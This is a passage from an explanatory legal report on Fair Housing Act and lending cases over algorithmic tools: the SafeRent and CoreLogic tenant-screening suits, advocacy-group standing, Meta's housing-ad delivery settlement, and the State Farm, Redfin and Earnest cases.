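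The more important terms restrict scoring. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a voucher holder's score, or a recommendation based on that score, unless civil rights experts have validated the model for fairness, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that landlords who request a score must certify that the applicant has no voucher. The limits apply nationwide, according to a news story reprinted by Cohen Milstein, one of the law firms that brought the case.

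The settlement removes the score from these decisions but does not require SafeRent to add vouchers to its existing model, publish the model's weights or report scores by race. Landlords still receive an applicant's background information and can reject someone over an old debt. The agreement does not count ordinary credit scores, such as FICO, as tenant screening scores. A Black applicant without a voucher can still get a SafeRent Score from a model that relies on credit history. A voucher holder with poor credit but years of on-time rent payments may do better when a person reads the file, but that depends on the landlord.

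SafeRent denied wrongdoing. The *Final Approval Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts, 2024) bars anyone from using the settlement as evidence of liability, and it certified the groups of applicants only for the settlement. No court decided whether the score predicts missed rent when a public agency pays most of the rent, though SafeRent's defence at trial would probably have depended on this.

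### Vendors that set their own weights

The Second Circuit did not say how its reasoning would apply to a product like the SafeRent Score. The table compares what Bryant found about CrimSAFE with what Louis alleged about the score:

| | CrimSAFE | SafeRent Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who chooses what counts? | The landlord, from the vendor's menu | The vendor |
| Who sets the weights? | Nobody, since a record either matches or does not | The vendor |
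| Who sets the cut-off? | The landlord sets the look-back period | The landlord sets the minimum score |
| What can the landlord see? | The full record, by default | The score, but not how the vendor calculates it |
| Who makes the final decision? | The landlord | The landlord |

The Second Circuit stressed that the screening policies did not originate with CoreLogic, whereas a vendor that sells a score sets the score's weights. The landlord's cut-off then affects how large the disparity is more than whether there is one. In the earlier example of a lender's scores, Black applicants had a lower approval rate at every cut-off from 65 to 85. By contrast, a CrimSAFE user could set every look-back period to zero and flag hardly anyone. Some landlords may also do little more than pass on the vendor's decision. The company that rejected Louis told her it did not accept appeals and could not override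 the result.

A vendor could answer that the landlord still picks the minimum score and decides whether to sign the lease, so the denial again comes after the first step. Douglas's landlord reversed its rejection when she appealed, which supports that answer. The conduit theory also comes from cases about biased supervisors, so it fits poorly with a claim that doesn't require bias.

A vendor that sets its own weights seems more exposed to liability than CoreLogic was, especially if its clients follow the score automatically. An auditor can use the vendor's records to measure how often they do. The claim that landlords exercise independent judgement is weak if they reject 97 percent of the applicants the vendor marks "decline", and much stronger if they reject 60 percent.

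The ruling also gives vendors a reason to add settings and disclaimers that clients may never use. CrimSAFE's default message told landlords to check the records and apply their own policies, and this helped CoreLogic even though the on-site employee had not followed it.

The ruling binds federal courts only in Connecticut, New York and Vermont. Kelley, in Massachusetts, had already treated CoreLogic's trial win as different from her case because it concerned another product and came after both sides had presented evidence. But she relied heavily on an early decision that let the same Connecticut case proceed, and that decision now carries less weight.

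Landlords, in turn, cannot count on blaming the vendor. Kelley also refused to dismiss the claims against the company that rejected Louis, and a landlord in that position may have to justify a formula it has never seen.

### When an advocacy group can sue

The Second Circuit also dismissed the Connecticut Fair Housing Center from the case. For decades, courts had read *Havens* to let a group sue if a defendant's conduct frustrated its mission and made it divert resources. The Supreme Court narrowed that reading in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), a case about an abortion drug. It held that a group cannot create its own injury by spending money to oppose a defendant's conduct. The group in *Havens* was different because false information about vacancies directly interfered with its housing counselling service.

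The Center had investigated CoreLogic, helped applicants and rewritten its own training materials, all of which the court classed as advocacy and information. That ended the claim on behalf of Black applicants, because the Arroyos are Latino and could not bring it themselves. The Center had tried to withdraw five months after the oral argument, but the judges refused, saying it was too late to save time or money.

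A group that finds homes for people is in a stronger position to sue. The Community Action Agency of Somerville, which joined Louis's suit, had helped 29 tenants with vouchers in a year and said that every rejection over a low score made extra work for its staff. Judge Kelley accepted this as an injury in 2023. The agency's work resembles the counselling in *Havens*, so the injury would probably still qualify, although a strict judge could call the extra work a diversion of resources.

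This matters more for algorithms than for hostile landlords, because an applicant sees only their own rejection, and often only a group that hears from many applicants can notice a pattern. A group with no injury of its own now has to find a rejected applicant from every protected class the model may harm.

### Meta's targets for housing advertisements

*United States v. Meta* concerned who saw housing advertisements, so the harm did not depend on a landlord's decision. The Justice Department described it as its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The June 2022 complaint challenged the targeting options Meta gave advertisers, a tool that found users who resembled an advertiser's existing customers, and the delivery system, which academic researchers had tested with paired advertisements. It alleged both disparate treatment and disparate impact.

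Meta settled at once. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act, withdrew the customer-matching tool and agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System. The system compares the people who see a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it under the advertiser's settings. If women are half the eligible audience but only 38 percent of those who see the advertisement, the variance is 12 percentage points, and the system adjusts delivery to reduce it. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates the racial mix of each audience with a version of BISG.

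In January 2023 the two sides agreed on targets to meet by the end of that year. The variance by sex had to be no more than 10 percent for 91.7 percent of the housing advertisements covered, and the variance by estimated race had to be within the same limit for 81.0 percent. An outside reviewer checked compliance.

These standards are unusually clear, but they are not legal thresholds. No court decided whether the original system broke the law or how large a variance would. The targets allowed nearly a fifth of the advertisements to exceed the limit for race. The comparison also starts from the eligible audience, so it cannot detect a skew that the advertiser creates by choosing where to advertise. The agreement was due to expire on 27 June 2026. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets, although it must still comply with the Fair Housing Act. The revised system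 is still some evidence that a platform can reduce such gaps while selling advertising, which could help a challenger who has to propose a less discriminatory alternative.

### Insurance claims, house prices and colleges

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Chicago in 2022, Black homeowners alleged that the insurer picked out claims for extra scrutiny using software that relied on proxies for race. They cited a survey of about 800 customers in the Midwest, in which Black customers were 39 percent more likely than white customers to report having to submit extra paperwork. In September 2023 a judge allowed a disparate impact claim over the terms and services of insurance to proceed, but dismissed claims under two other parts of the Fair Housing Act.

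The survey measured what happened to customers but did not examine the software's role. Human claims handlers could have produced the same gap, as could differences in the type or size of the claims. The court found the link between software and delay plausible but did not decide whether it existed.

In 2020, the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups sued Redfin over a simple pricing rule. The online estate agency did not offer its full service for homes below a minimum price, which varied by market. The groups alleged that price acted as a proxy for race, and compared the service offered in mostly white and mostly non-white ZIP codes. Redfin said it could not cover its agents' pay on the cheapest sales. It settled in 2022 for $4 million and agreed to change its minimum prices and serve more low-priced homes in several cities. The settlement did not resolve whether the cost of paying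 agents would have justified the disparity.

Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student lender. Like the dispute over Upstart, the case concerned a lender's use of applicants' colleges, though it did not involve housing. Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and the Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. She also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest agreed to test them and to adopt written rules for governing them. Because the case settled, no court ruled on whether a college's default rate is a legitimate sign of an individual's creditworthiness.

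### Naming the practice and getting the evidence

Challengers do best when they can identify the specific practice that harms them, such as Redfin's minimum price or Earnest's use of a default rate as an input. Carmen Arroyo's disability claim against CoreLogic failed because she could not do this. CoreLogic staff had wrongly told her that she needed a power of attorney to see her son's file, and she argued that this harmed disabled people. But the company had never had another such request from a court-appointed guardian, and the Second Circuit held that one employee's departure from written procedures is not a policy.

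A learned model should pass that test easily, because it applies the same formula to everyone. It is harder to satisfy a judge who wants to know which part of the formula causes the disparity. Kelley let Louis challenge the SafeRent Score as a whole and left open which factors drove any disparity. To identify those factors, an expert would need access to the model in order to run it with inputs removed.

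Getting a company's records takes a court order or an agreement, and these cases made little of that information public. SafeRent settled less than nine months after the ruling, so there is no trial record of how its score works. CoreLogic did not produce a list of the Connecticut properties that used CrimSAFE. A state attorney general can demand a company's records before deciding whether to sue, but a private plaintiff generally has to survive a motion to dismiss first, using whatever public statistics she can find.

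Settling often makes sense for both sides, because applicants get money and new practices years sooner and the company keeps its model private. But it also means courts seldom rule on the statistics. None of the rulings described here decides how large a gap in a model's scores challengers must show, whether they can use estimated race to prove it, or how accurate an alternative model has to be. The 2020 CoreLogic decision covers what counts as adequate data most fully, but it is only one trial judge's refusal to end the case, which the challengers later lost for other reasons.
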